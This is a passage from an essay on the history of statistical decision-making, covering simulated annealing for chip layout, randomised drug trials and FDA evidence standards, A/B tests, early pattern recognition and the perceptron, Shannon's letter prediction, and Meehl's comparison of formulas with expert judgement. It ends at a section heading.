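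An obvious method is to swap two components, keep the swap if it improves the layout, and continue until no swap helps. This usually gets stuck in a layout that no single swap can improve but that is far from the best. Metalworkers have a similar problem: a metal that cools too quickly traps defects, so they *anneal* it, letting it cool slowly. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, imitated this on a computer:

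1. Start with a high "temperature" T, which is just a number that controls the search.
2. Swap two components at random and calculate the change in cost, Δ.
3. Keep the swap if the cost falls or stays the same. If it rises, keep the swap with probability e^(−Δ/T).
4. After many swaps, lower T a little and repeat, until the layout stops changing.

At a temperature of 10, the program keeps 61 per cent of swaps that add 5 to the cost, but at a temperature of 1 it keeps fewer than 1 per cent of them. The general arrangement therefore takes shape first, and the details are settled later as the temperature falls.

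Kirkpatrick and his colleagues at IBM looked for a way to divide a microprocessor of about 5,000 logic gates between two chips, keeping the halves about equal and using as few external connections, or pins, as possible. A random division needed about 3,000 pins on each chip. Accepting only changes that improved the division reduced this to about 700, and annealing reduced it to 353 on one chip and 321 on the other. For the module with 98 chips, the program tried 250,000 swaps in 12 minutes and produced a layout that, by the program's estimate, used about 10 per cent less wire than the designers' own.

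Annealing is certain to find the best layout only if the cooling is impractically slow. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this mattered little, because such problems have many good solutions of nearly equal quality. They thought searching for the best one was not worthwhile, and Simon's house seller stopped searching for much the same reason.

Designers had also made the problem easier by building circuits from *standard cells*, small blocks whose internal layout is already designed. Shahookar and Mazumder, in *VLSI Cell Placement Techniques*, explain that the cells have equal heights but varying widths and sit in rows, with space for wires between the rows. The program only has to choose each cell's position and orientation. Because the total area of the cells is fixed, shortening the wires also makes the chip smaller, so the designer can use one objective for both. With irregularly shaped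 blocks, some space is wasted, and the shortest wires may not give the smallest chip. The program can estimate a wire's length as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the pins it joins, which is quick enough to repeat after every swap.

Sechen and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (1985), in *The TimberWolf Placement and Routing Package*, applied annealing to industrial circuits made of standard cells. The cells differ in width, so a swap can make them overlap. The program allowed overlaps at first but penalised them in its objective function, so that they disappeared as the temperature fell. On circuits of 800 to 2,700 cells, the finished chips were 30 to 57 per cent smaller than those from an existing program. *Generic Global Placement and Floorplanning* describes a later method, based on simulated forces between cells, whose wires were 8 per cent shorter on average than TimberWolf's.

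Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* quotes Recht's explanation that designers could optimise chips because they made them "hermetically sealed and perfectly controlled". The X-29's designers could not isolate their aircraft from the air around it. Chip designers can also check a layout before manufacture and rerun the program if something is wrong. Better layouts made computers faster, which let engineers run more demanding optimisation programs, including the ones that laid out the next chips.

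## Randomised trials become a rule for approving drugs and software, from 1946

Nobody can calculate what a new drug will do to a patient the way a chip designer can calculate the length of the wires before a chip is built. Patients also vary at least as much as Rothamsted's plots. In 1946 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill applied Fisher's randomisation to tuberculosis patients. In 1962 the US Congress made controlled trials a condition for selling a new drug.

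### Fifty-five courses of streptomycin

Researchers discovered the antibiotic streptomycin in 1944 and soon found that it protected guinea pigs from tuberculosis. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* explains that tuberculosis of the brain's lining was easier to study than tuberculosis of the lungs, because it killed nearly everyone without treatment and so any survivor was evidence that the drug worked. Tuberculosis of the lungs was harder to study because its many stages responded differently and some patients recovered with rest alone.

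Britain could afford streptomycin for only 55 patients, according to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*, so drawing lots was a fair way to ration the drug as well as to test it. The Medical Research Council's trial accepted patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, fast-advancing tuberculosis in both lungs. The usual operation, collapsing a lung, was unsuitable for these patients, so their only alternative to streptomycin was bed rest.

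Hill drew up random numbers for each sex at each hospital. According to the 1948 report, quoted in *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, the organisers put the allocations in sealed envelopes marked only with the hospital's name and a number. Staff opened an envelope only after a panel had accepted the patient. Otherwise, a doctor who knew the next patient would get bed rest might have held back someone who seemed likely to benefit from the drug, much as Lanarkshire's teachers had given milk to the children who seemed to need it.

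After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7 per cent), against 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27 per cent). After five years, 32 of the streptomycin patients and 35 of the others had died. The drug's advantage did not last, largely because the bacteria became resistant to it, and doctors learned to combine it with other drugs.

### Two designs for the Salk vaccine

Polio struck only about one American child in 2,000 each year, so a trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine in 1954 needed hundreds of thousands of children. The charity that paid for the trial planned to offer the vaccine to second-graders and compare them with first- and third-graders. Critics persuaded it to assign children at random in some areas instead. Each child there whose parents agreed received either the vaccine or a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient, and neither families nor doctors knew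 which.

| Group | Children | Polio cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccine | 200,745 | 57 | 28 |
| Placebo areas: placebo | 201,229 | 142 | 71 |
| Placebo areas: no injection | 338,778 | 157 | 46 |
| Other areas: second grade, vaccine | 221,998 | 56 | 25 |
| Other areas: first and third grades | 725,173 | 391 | 54 |

Among the unvaccinated children, those who got the placebo had more polio than those who got no injection. Parents who agreed to the trial tended to be better off. Their children had grown up in cleaner homes and were less likely to have met the virus as babies, while their mothers' antibodies still protected them. The charity's original design therefore compared volunteers with a group that included both volunteers and non-volunteers. It showed a 53 per cent reduction in polio, against 60 per cent in the randomised comparison. The bias made the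 vaccine look less effective than it was, but where volunteers are healthier than average, the same design could make a useless vaccine look effective.

*Past, present, and future of Phase 3 vaccine trial design* credits these trials with setting a precedent for large-scale testing. Later accounts often describe the two designs as one. *Fool's-gold science*, for instance, describes a randomised trial of nearly two million children, but only about 400,000 were randomly assigned a treatment.

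### How "substantial evidence" came to mean two trials

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. The law referred to "adequate and well-controlled investigations", in the plural, but didn't specify the number of trials or a significance level. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took it to mean two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Recht (2025), in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, adds that the FDA and the companies settled on two randomised trials significant at the 0.05 level, although no written rule required this.

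At a two-sided significance level of 0.05, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing beneficial in one trial. Its chance of doing so in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Requiring two trials also makes it harder for good drugs to pass. If each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit, both will succeed only 81 per cent of the time.

In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug works or trials of similar drugs. Practice then changed a lot before the official default did. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

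### The FDA's proposals of 2026

In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the new default. They argued in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that a second trial guards mainly against inert substances that appear to work by chance. Companies now usually know how a drug acts and can measure whether it reaches its target. Another trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years. Prasad and Makary would still ask for more when a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial has a serious weakness.

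Their argument depends on how many of the drugs entering final trials actually work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and the trials pass 90 per cent of those that work and, by chance, 2.5 per cent of those that don't.

| Drugs that work | Good drugs approved after one trial | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |

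In the second case, requiring another trial would cut the useless share to under 1 per cent. The FDA acknowledged this dependence in June, in a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the usual level may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work and needlessly strict when earlier evidence is strong. A company relying on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or strong confirmatory evidence, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

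The figure of 6 in 10,000 also makes the old rule look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that the two trials go wrong independently. If the second trial copies the first, a flaw in the design will affect both. The FDA therefore considers two different trials more persuasive than two identical ones.

In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, one critic doubts that a single trial, even a large one, can reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for a common disease such as diabetes. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only with evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05". Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that in September 2026 their leaders opposed making one trial a rigid default. The FDA stopped taking comments on its draft that month and has not finalised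 it.

The FDA had already proposed wider use of Bayesian methods in January. Under its draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a company could agree in advance that a trial succeeds if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect worth having, and c is the required probability. The prior can include data from earlier trials. For example, the analysis behind Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infections that the FDA approved in 2022, combined data from a final trial and a smaller earlier one. Companies could also propose criteria that minimise expected loss, which is Wald's and Savage's approach.

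### A regulation agreed before the data arrive

Recht argues that the main purpose of a trial is to regulate. Drug companies want to sell drugs, engineers want to release features and academics want to publish papers. They and their overseers agree beforehand on a test that the drug, feature or paper must pass. He calls this *ex ante policy* and distinguishes it from drawing conclusions about the world once the data are in.

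His example is a rule to approve a treatment if

R ≥ t/√n

where R is the correlation between treatment and outcome, n is the number of patients and t is the agreed strictness. If the treatment does nothing, random assignment typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n in size, so t is the number of times the result must exceed ordinary luck. Setting t at 1.96 gives the usual 0.05 test. Recht thinks it might as well be 2.

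In the streptomycin trial, 51 treated patients survived six months and 4 died, against 38 and 14 of the others. The correlation between treatment and survival is

R = (51 × 14 − 4 × 38)/√(55 × 52 × 89 × 18) ≈ 0.26

With 107 patients, the correlation must exceed 1.96/√107, or 0.19, so streptomycin passes. At five years the correlation is only 0.09, and the drug fails. A company that could choose the date after seeing the results could therefore pick one when its drug passed. The correlation is also a poor guide to a treatment's value. In the randomised part of the Salk trial it was below 0.01, but with 400,000 children it only had to exceed 0.003.

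Recht's account resembles Neyman's inductive behaviour, except that many parties with different interests negotiate the rule. It explains why everyone faces the same conventional standard and why companies must name their outcome in advance. It also shows how the FDA's new flexibility makes planning harder. A company could plan for two trials at 0.05, but it cannot easily predict what officials will find "highly persuasive", and Arnold & Porter suggests asking for examples.

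Many statisticians regard the randomised trial chiefly as a way to establish causes. Suppose regulators kept the formula but let doctors choose who received streptomycin. The rule would be just as public and just as fixed in advance, but a useless drug would pass if doctors gave it to the patients most likely to survive. The regulation protects patients only because random assignment makes it hard to explain a large correlation by anything except the drug. Recht accepts that randomisation removes such biases, but treats causation as secondary to the decision. That may describe what regulators do with a trial, but they need the causal argument to explain why they should require random assignment rather than another agreed procedure.

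### A/B tests

Software companies use the same design, which they call an *A/B test*. They show two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and release the new one if it improves an agreed measure. In 2012 an employee of Microsoft's search engine Bing suggested moving some of each advertisement's text into its headline. The idea was given low priority and went untested for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12 per cent, which was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Ron Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experiments, and Stefan Thomke described the case in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2017.

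Kohavi and his colleagues also reported a test in which a bug made Bing's search results much worse. Searches per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The experiment correctly showed that the bug caused these increases, but a rule that rewarded searches and revenue would have approved it. The fault would have been in the choice of measure, as it was with Dantzig's computer and the vinegar. Kohavi's team recommended counting how often users came back instead.

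### What a threshold of 0.05 leaves out

A significance level does not include the losses from wrong decisions. If little was known beforehand, passing at the usual level corresponds to a probability of about 97.5 per cent that the drug works. By the doctor's threshold rule, requiring that probability means treating the approval of a useless drug as 39 times as bad as the rejection of a good one. That ratio may be reasonable for a headache pill, but it is harder to defend for a drug against a fatal disease with no other treatment.

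The economist Charles Manski has argued since the early 2000s that people choosing treatments should use Wald's decision theory instead of significance tests. His *empirical success rule* is to pick whichever treatment did better in the trial. Suppose 10 of 50 patients die on the old treatment and 5 of 50 on the new one. The correlation of 0.14 is below the hurdle of 0.20, so Recht's rule keeps the old treatment. Manski's rule selects the new one, because nothing in the data favours the old one and a mistake in either direction would lead to more deaths.

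A regulator can answer that companies choose which drugs to submit. If a trial costs $50 million and a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing, a company can expect to profit from testing one only if approval is worth more than $2 billion. Under the empirical success rule, a useless drug has about a 1 in 2 chance of passing, so approval would only need to be worth more than $100 million. The economist Aleksey Tetenov developed this defence of strict tests in 2016. The threshold it justifies depends on the cost of trials and the profit from approval, and would equal 0.05 only by coincidence.

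Raw results can also mislead someone who compares many options, because the highest estimates tend to be the most inflated by chance. Moon (2026), in *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, studied small changes in spending across 127 government policies. Choosing the changes from the raw estimates lowered estimated welfare, whereas first pulling the noisier estimates towards the results of similar policies raised it.

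Manski's rule and a significance test both require a decision now. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, add a third option, paying for another study before deciding. They use minimax regret to find the *A-value*, the highest cost at which the extra study is still worthwhile. Suppose two programmes have the same p-value, but one has an estimated benefit and standard error ten times as large as the other's. Its A-value is also ten times as large if each follow-up study is as precise as the original, because the loss from a wrong decision could be ten times as large.

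Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied this to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million expansion of each. The median A-value was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000, so a few programmes accounted for most of the value of further research. If each new study cost $500,000, only three programmes were worth studying again. They left out the benefits that people miss while waiting for a new study, which they consider acceptable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. For patients who may die within six months, as in the streptomycin trial, the delay could matter more than the cost of the study.

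### Learning while treating

In 1933 the American researcher William R. Thompson proposed giving each new patient in a trial a treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one. Suppose every cure rate is equally likely at the start, then the first patient on A recovers and the first on B does not. The probability that A is better is now 5/6, so the third patient has a 5/6 chance of receiving A. As results accumulate, fewer patients get the worse treatment.

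Giving more patients the better treatment helps those in the trial but makes the comparison less precise. If 100 patients are split evenly, 50 get the worse treatment. With a fixed 90/10 split in favour of the better treatment, a trial needs 278 patients for the same precision. Only 28 of them get the worse treatment, but if patients arrive at the same rate, the trial takes nearly three times as long, and patients outside it wait longer for the result.

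In a University of Michigan trial published in 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues tested a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies with failing lungs. They used a related method that raises the odds of assigning the next baby to whichever treatment is succeeding. The first baby received the machine and survived. The second received ordinary care and died. The next ten all received the machine and survived. The method had spared babies a treatment that was probably worse, but with only one baby in ordinary care, the trial convinced few doctors. A British trial with 185 babies, published in 1996, settled the question. Of the 93 babies offered the machine, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 who were not offered it. Other hospitals would accept this evidence, but obtaining it meant assigning about half the babies to ordinary care, where more of them died.

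Changing the odds of assignment during a trial can also bias the result if the mix of patients shifts. If milder cases arrive later, when most patients are receiving A, A will look better than it is. Companies can limit this by randomising within short periods, much as Fisher randomised within blocks of neighbouring plots. For complex adaptive designs, the FDA expects companies to simulate many trials in advance and show that a useless drug would rarely pass.

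### Carrying a result to other patients

A result that is correct for the patients in a trial can be wrong for other patients. Suppose a drug saves 20 lives per 100 patients under 60 but causes 5 extra deaths per 100 patients aged 60 or over. If 80 per cent of a trial's patients are under 60, the average benefit is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 lives per 100. In a hospital where only 20 per cent are under 60, it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that randomisation does not solve this problem, and that applying a result elsewhere requires knowing why the treatment works.

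One reply is that the hospital can recalculate the average for its own patients, as in this example. That works if the trial reported the age groups separately and if age is the difference that matters. Recalculating cannot help with people the trial excluded, and the streptomycin trial accepted nobody over 30. Defenders of trials can also point out a problem with using the hospital's past records instead. Those records describe the right patients, but the hospital's doctors chose who received the drug.

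The FDA asks for trials in different groups of patients, or for evidence that the groups are similar. For a diabetes drug, it suggests one trial in people who have only changed their diet and exercise, and another in people already taking two or three medicines. For children, it may accept the adult trials if the disease, the drug's action and the response to treatment are similar enough.

Bayesian methods allow a compromise by using the adult results as the prior for a small trial in children. Suppose adults improved by 10 points and children by 4, and the average squared error of the children's result is 3. If officials think the adult figure could easily be wrong for children, they might give it a squared error of 9. Combining the two results with the weights Kalman's filter uses then gives an estimate of 5.5. If they trust the adult figure more and choose 1, the estimate is 8.5. FDA reviewers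 made a judgement of this kind for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin. They decided that the adult data were relevant because the disease has similar biology in children, even though it progresses differently.

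## Prediction from past cases: pattern recognition and the contest with expert judgement, from 1954

A drug regulator makes one decision for thousands of patients, whereas a machine that sorts cheques must decide about each digit separately, using only the marks on the paper and whatever its designers know about earlier digits. In the 1950s engineers recognised this as the kind of problem Wald had studied. Meanwhile, psychologists compared formulas with experts at predicting crime, illness and success at college, and the formulas usually did at least as well.

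### Reading characters with Wald's theory

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow designed a character reader as a statistical decision rule. The states are the characters someone may have printed, and the observation is a smudged pattern of ink. The machine can name a character or reject the pattern and leave it to a clerk.

Suppose a misreading has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. A mark has a 70 per cent chance of being a 3 and a 30 per cent chance of being an 8. Calling it a 3 has an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the loss from a rejection, so the machine should reject it. In general, the machine should name the most likely character only if that character's probability is at least 80 per cent. If clerks become more expensive and the loss from a rejection rises to 0.4, the required probability falls to 60 per cent, and the machine should read this mark as a 3.

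To compute these probabilities, Chow needed to know how common the characters were and how likely each was to produce each pattern of ink. An engineer could work this out for printed type with simple random noise, but nobody could for handwriting, which made methods that learn directly from examples attractive.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced one such method, the *perceptron*, in 1957. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is positive. Let x be the list of measurements, w the list of weights, and y the correct class, written as +1 or −1. After each mistake, the machine changes its weights by the rule

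w ← w + yx

Suppose the machine must learn to tell which half of a card is darker, where "right" is coded as +1 and "left" as −1. One card has a darkness of 3 on the left and 1 on the right, and another has 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The weights start at zero, and the machine answers "left" if the weighted total is zero or less.

| Card (left, right) | Correct answer | Total | Machine's answer | Weights afterwards |
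|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Left | 0 | Left | (0, 0) |
| (1, 2) | Right | 0 | Left | (1, 2) |
| (3, 1) | Left | 5 | Right | (−2, 1) |
| (1, 2) | Right | 0 | Left | (−1, 3) |
| (3, 1) | Left | 0 | Left | (−1, 3) |
| (1, 2) | Right | 5 | Right | (−1, 3) |

After three mistakes, the machine gets both cards right. Mathematicians soon proved that if some set of weights separates the two classes, the machine makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. If each example's measurements are drawn as an arrow, R is the length of the longest arrow, and γ is the distance from the best dividing line to the nearest example. For these cards R² is 3² + 1² = 10 and γ is 1, so the machine could have made at most ten mistakes.

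The theorem covers only the cards used in training. For a new card with darkness 2 on the left and 1 on the right, the total is −2 + 3 = 1, so the machine outputs "right" when the correct answer is "left".

For some problems, no weights work. Suppose the machine should answer "yes" if exactly one half of the card is dark. Let u and v be the weights for the two halves and b a constant added to the total. With one half dark, the total is u + b or v + b. Both must be positive, so their sum, u + v + 2b, must be positive. But the totals for a blank card and a fully dark one, b and u + v + b, must not be positive, and they have the same sum, so this is a contradiction. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in a 1969 book. Later neural networks avoid this limit by passing the measurements through several layers of weights.

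### Testing on cases the designer has not used

Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on past cases is an example of *empirical risk minimisation*. Given n past cases, each with measurements xᵢ and a known answer yᵢ, a loss function L and a set F of possible rules, the designer picks the rule f in F that minimises

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The designer wants a low average loss on future cases but can compute the average only on past ones. In a passage from his book quoted in Programmable Mutter, Recht describes the task as filling in a spreadsheet where each row is an example and new rows will arrive with one column missing. The designer tries many formulas on the complete rows and keeps the one that best predicts that column.

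When a designer tries many formulas, a useless one may fit the past cases by chance. Suppose 1,000 useless rules each predict 20 yes-or-no outcomes by tossing a coin. There is a 72 per cent chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more right, but that rule will get only about half of the next 20 right. The danger is much smaller with 10,000 past cases, because there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every one of the 1,000 rules has an error rate on those cases within 2.3 percentage points of its true rate. From the 1960s the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how such guarantees extend to infinite sets of rules, such as all possible weights for a perceptron.

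A simpler protection is to set some cases aside and use them only for testing. Around 1960 Bill Highleyman of Bell Laboratories collected 1,800 letters and digits that 50 people had printed by hand, each character reduced to a 12-by-12 grid of black and white cells. He shared the data so that other researchers could compare methods on the same characters, and he analysed how best to divide a sample between designing a machine and testing it. In 1968 John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart reported that general statistical methods had misread 42 to 60 per cent of the characters. They reduced the error rate to 32 per cent by first detecting edges in the images.

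Duda and Hart's textbook *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973) taught many engineers to treat recognition as a decision problem. In its opening example, a lumber mill sorts birch from ash by the brightness of the wood. The book then sets out the general theory, which assigns a probability to each class and a loss to each mistake, much as Chow had done.

Shared data and a hidden test set later became the standard way to compare methods in machine learning. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, object that a good test score is weak evidence of how a method will perform on cases from a different population. If a designer tests a character reader on new samples from the same 50 writers, the result may not hold for a 51st. They propose returning to Wald's approach and choosing the method with the smallest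 worst-case regret over all the populations that might supply the training data or the future cases. Designers must then state how different the future cases might be, but Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the calculation is often very demanding. A hidden test set is far easier to use, and it is enough when new cases come from the same source.

### Guessing the next letter

The American mathematician Claude Shannon had studied a problem with the same structure before Chow. In 1948 he showed how to imitate English using only a book. A person picks a letter at random, opens the book elsewhere, reads until that letter appears, and writes down the letter that follows it. They then repeat the process with the new letter. Using pairs of letters instead of single ones makes the result look more like English, because each choice depends on more of the preceding text.

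In 1951 Shannon turned this into a test of prediction. A person guessed a passage one letter at a time, learning the correct letter after each guess. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 89 times. From such experiments, he estimated that each letter in a long English text carries between 0.6 and 1.3 *bits* of information. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, the figure would be about 4.75 bits.

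In the terms of pattern recognition, the preceding text is x and the next letter is y. A program that gives each possible letter a probability can be scored by

−(1/n) Σ log₂ p(next letter | preceding text)

where a lower score is better. A program that treats all 27 symbols as equally likely scores 4.75 bits. One way to improve on this is to count how often each letter has followed the same text before, but the counts soon run out. Ten preceding symbols can form 27¹⁰ combinations, about 200 trillion, and most of them never occur in any library.

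Large language models replace the table of counts with a neural network, whose weights let it use similar passages as well as identical ones. They predict *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Developers first train them by minimising essentially the same average over enormous amounts of text, which is a form of empirical risk minimisation. They then train the models further, for example on people's ratings of their answers, so Shannon's problem does not fully describe a finished chatbot.

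### Meehl's question and Burgess's parole score

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether formulas could also predict what people would do. He compared the accuracy of two ways of combining the same information about a person. A clinician weighs the information informally, while a formula or table gives the same prediction for everyone with the same record.

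Many people thought that statistics could not apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Each either will or will not offend again, he argued, for reasons in his own life. Bradford Hill, who had designed the streptomycin trial, later answered a similar objection in medicine. If every patient is unique, he said, doctors cannot learn from their earlier patients either. Clinicians, then, also rely on past cases, but Hill's reply does not settle whether they use them better than a formula does.

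The earliest comparison Meehl found came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess had studied men released on parole in the 1920s. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) describes how Burgess took 21 facts from each man's file, including his offence, age and work record. At Joliet prison, 28.4 per cent of parolees violated their parole, compared with 12.2 per cent of those who had worked regularly and 44.4 per cent of those who had never worked. Each man received one point for every fact that placed him in a group with a below-average violation rate.

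| Points | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 10–13 | 395 | 20% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76% |

Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions, though they could set aside doubtful cases. Published accounts give two sets of results for the score because they apply different cut-offs to the Joliet figures. One set is in Meehl's book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and the other is in Recht (2025), *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

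| Method | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Another psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, predicting success from 7 points | 76% | 69% |
| Score, predicting success from 10 points | 86% | 51% |

The choice of cut-off depends on the losses, as it did for the doctor. A cut-off of 7 points is right for 757 of the 1,000 men, against 722 for a cut-off of 10, but it would release 209 men who go on to break parole, against 83. If releasing such a man is 1.5 times as bad as holding one who would have succeeded, 10 is the better cut-off. Accuracy alone also understates how useful the score is. Predicting success for everyone would be right for 715 of the 1,000 men, but would not separate those with a 1.5 per cent violation rate from those with a 76 per cent rate.

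Burgess's figures are probably slightly too favourable, because he awarded the points using the violation rates of the same men whose conduct he then "predicted". Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, consider the effect negligible because the sample was large and Burgess did not fit any weights. Vold split 1,192 Minnesota parolees into two nearly equal groups and published tables for each, so readers can check whether a pattern in one group also appears in the other. Nobody could observe how the men who were refused parole would have behaved, so a score based only on released men may be wrong for men whom a board would normally keep in prison.

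Some critics objected almost immediately that every factor counted equally, as the sociologist Schuessler notes. The choice of factors raises a more serious problem. One was the nationality of the man's father, so a man could lose a point for something he couldn't control. A factor can be an unjust reason to keep someone in prison even if it makes the score more accurate on average. Burgess himself hoped to make parole fairer and more liberal, according to Recht.

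Illinois began using such predictions in 1933. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, describes a table in use at Joliet with the same number of cases and range of violation rates as the one from the 1920s. By then the Depression had put millions out of work, so an irregular work record may no longer have meant what it did when Burgess collected the data.

### What the later comparisons found

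Other studies gave the experts more of an advantage. In 1939 a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting two numbers, their rank at school and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors predicted the same grades from those two numbers, scores on several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For men, the correlation with actual grades was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors. For women, it was 0.70 and 0.69.

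In a similar study of 543 students, 11 of 14 counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and none of the other three was significantly better. When counsellors saw the equation's prediction before making their own, they still tended to be less accurate than the equation, though this result was of borderline significance.

Experts can be good at gathering information even when they are poor at combining it. Grove and Meehl describe a scale for predicting how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electric shock treatment. Its 30 items included impressions that only a psychiatrist could supply. The scale was right for about 81 per cent of the patients, while psychiatrists making an overall judgement were right for about 45 per cent.

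Meehl was more cautious about the early evidence than his reputation suggests. By 1954 he had found 16 to 20 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, and in all but one the formulas predicted about as well or better. But nearly all the studies concerned education, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness, and he often knew little about the clinicians' skill. He did not think the evidence yet justified a general law.

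*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. They were clearly better in 46 per cent of the studies, about equal in 48 per cent and clearly worse in under 6 per cent. Grove and Meehl, who had earlier reported almost the same totals, give 60 per cent correct against 50 per cent as an example of a clear difference.

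No study gave the formula more information than the expert, and in most the expert had more. Experience and professional training made little difference. The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common, so they did not reveal a field in which clinicians are reliably better. These results are strong evidence that experts often combine information badly. They do not show that experts have nothing to add, because the studies did not test formulas that included the expert's opinion.

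### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the way researchers set up the contest largely determines the winner. His argument builds on Wald's theory:

1. Before the contest, everyone agrees on a score S(p, y) for predicting p when the outcome is y, which is either 0 or 1. Only the average score over all N people counts.
2. A prediction may depend only on a person's record, so people with identical records must get the same prediction.
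3. Sort the people into groups with identical records. Let nₓ be the number of people with record x, and qₓ the share of them who have the outcome.
4. The average score is then Σ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)], where the sum runs over the groups.
5. Each group's prediction pₓ affects only that group's term, so we can find the best prediction for each group separately. It depends only on the score and on qₓ, which is a statistic.

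Suppose 70 per cent of the people in a group have the outcome and the score is the share of correct predictions. Always predicting the outcome scores 70 per cent. Predicting it at random 70 per cent of the time, to reflect the variety of the group, scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent on average.

The best prediction depends on the score. The *Brier score* applies to probability forecasts and gives each one a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the same group, where the event happens in 70 per cent of cases, a forecast of 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100 per cent has an average penalty of 0.3. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is always the group's rate. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the way the choice of measure determines the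 best decision.

The argument is correct, but it concerns the best possible rule, which nobody has in advance. A designer has to estimate each group's rate from past cases, and detailed records leave too few cases in each group. If each of Burgess's 21 factors is either favourable or unfavourable, there are 2²¹ possible records, about two million, for only 1,000 men. He could make predictions only by treating men with the same number of favourable factors as alike. Rates also change over time. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades.

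Recht goes too far in describing the superiority of formulas as true almost by definition. A clinician could also learn the group rates and predict from them. In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, clinicians had extra information, so they could have won even if Recht's argument is correct. They rarely did, which is an empirical finding about how people judge. They may, for example, give too much weight to a vivid detail, or judge the same record differently on different days.

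### The professor with a broken leg

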